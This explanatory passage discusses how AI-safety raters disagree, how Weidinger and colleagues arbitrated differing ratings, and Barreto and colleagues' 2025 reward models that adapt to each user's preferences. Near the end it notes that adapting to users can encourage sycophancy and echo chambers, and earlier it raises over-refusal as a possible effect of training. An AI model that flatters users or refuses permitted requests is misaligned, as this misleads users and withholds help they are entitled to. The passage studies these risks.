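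Weidinger and colleagues also had a safeguard against idiosyncratic raters. Two people rated each conversation on a four-point scale and explained their answers. If their ratings differed by at least two points, a third person with the same kind of background or expertise read both explanations and gave another rating. These arbitrators usually weighed the two arguments instead of picking a side. The procedure resembles the court's search for a reasonable group member, but it misses quirks that both raters share, because their ratings would be too close to trigger arbitration.

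Matching has practical limits too. The researchers couldn't recruit as many non-binary people, Asian men or Hispanic men as they wanted, and they matched only on gender and ethnicity. They also used the ratings to test a model, so their results don't show whether training on matched ratings would make its responses less offensive or increase over-refusal.

### Letting each user choose

A developer can avoid some of these conflicts by giving different users different responses. If 51% of people prefer one answer and 49% another, always giving the first disappoints 49% of users every time, while choosing at random in those proportions disappoints each user about half the time. Barreto, Dumoulin and colleagues (2025) use this example in *Capturing Individual Human Preferences with Reward Features* to argue for reward models that adapt to each user.

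The reward model first learns a set of features from many raters' choices, labeled by rater. A new user then compares a few dozen pairs of responses. The features stay fixed, and the software estimates only that user's preference vector, a list of weights for how much each feature matters to them. Suppose response B is one point better than response A on polish and one point worse on respect. A user who gives polish a weight of 1 and respect a weight of 0.2 gets B, while a user who gives them weights of 1 and 2 gets A.

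The researchers tested the method mainly on simulated raters. When the raters had opposing preferences, an ordinary reward model predicted new users' choices no better than chance, while the adaptive one did much better. The adaptive model helped little when the new users' tastes were close to the average. In another test, both models chose among 40 responses for users who cared about simple features such as length and alliteration. After 30 comparisons, one simulated user preferred the adaptive model's choice 66% of the time, excluding ties.

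This doesn't yet give users control over a tolerance threshold, because the threshold cancels out when responses are compared in pairs. A user would also have to flag unacceptable responses or adjust a setting. And if too few of the original raters noticed condescension, the model may have no feature for it, so a user who does notice it would have nothing to adjust.

Personal thresholds suit matters of taste because the person who chooses also lives with the result. If a tutor's more polished answers are also condescending, a user who doesn't mind can have them, and another can have plainer ones. They don't have to agree, and a user with unusual tastes affects nobody else.

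The argument fails when other people bear the harm. Someone who asks how to make a poison may have a very high tolerance threshold, but the potential victims have not agreed to it. The same is true when a user plans to post an insulting joke about a colleague. In *Ellison*, the man who wrote the letters did not get to decide how much attention his colleague had to put up with.

Personal thresholds don't suit factual errors either, since users can't make an informed choice about mistakes they don't notice. Barreto and colleagues want developers to separate real differences of taste from denial of facts and departures from widely shared ethical norms. They also warn that adapting to users can encourage sycophancy and create echo chambers. Their method only chooses among responses the language model has already written, which could limit these risks, but only if those responses are accurate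 and harmless.

A developer could set a common limit for harm to others and let users choose a stricter one for themselves. A user who wants no jokes about religion can avoid them without taking them away from anyone else, but a user who wants a more lenient limit would need the agreement of the people the jokes are about.
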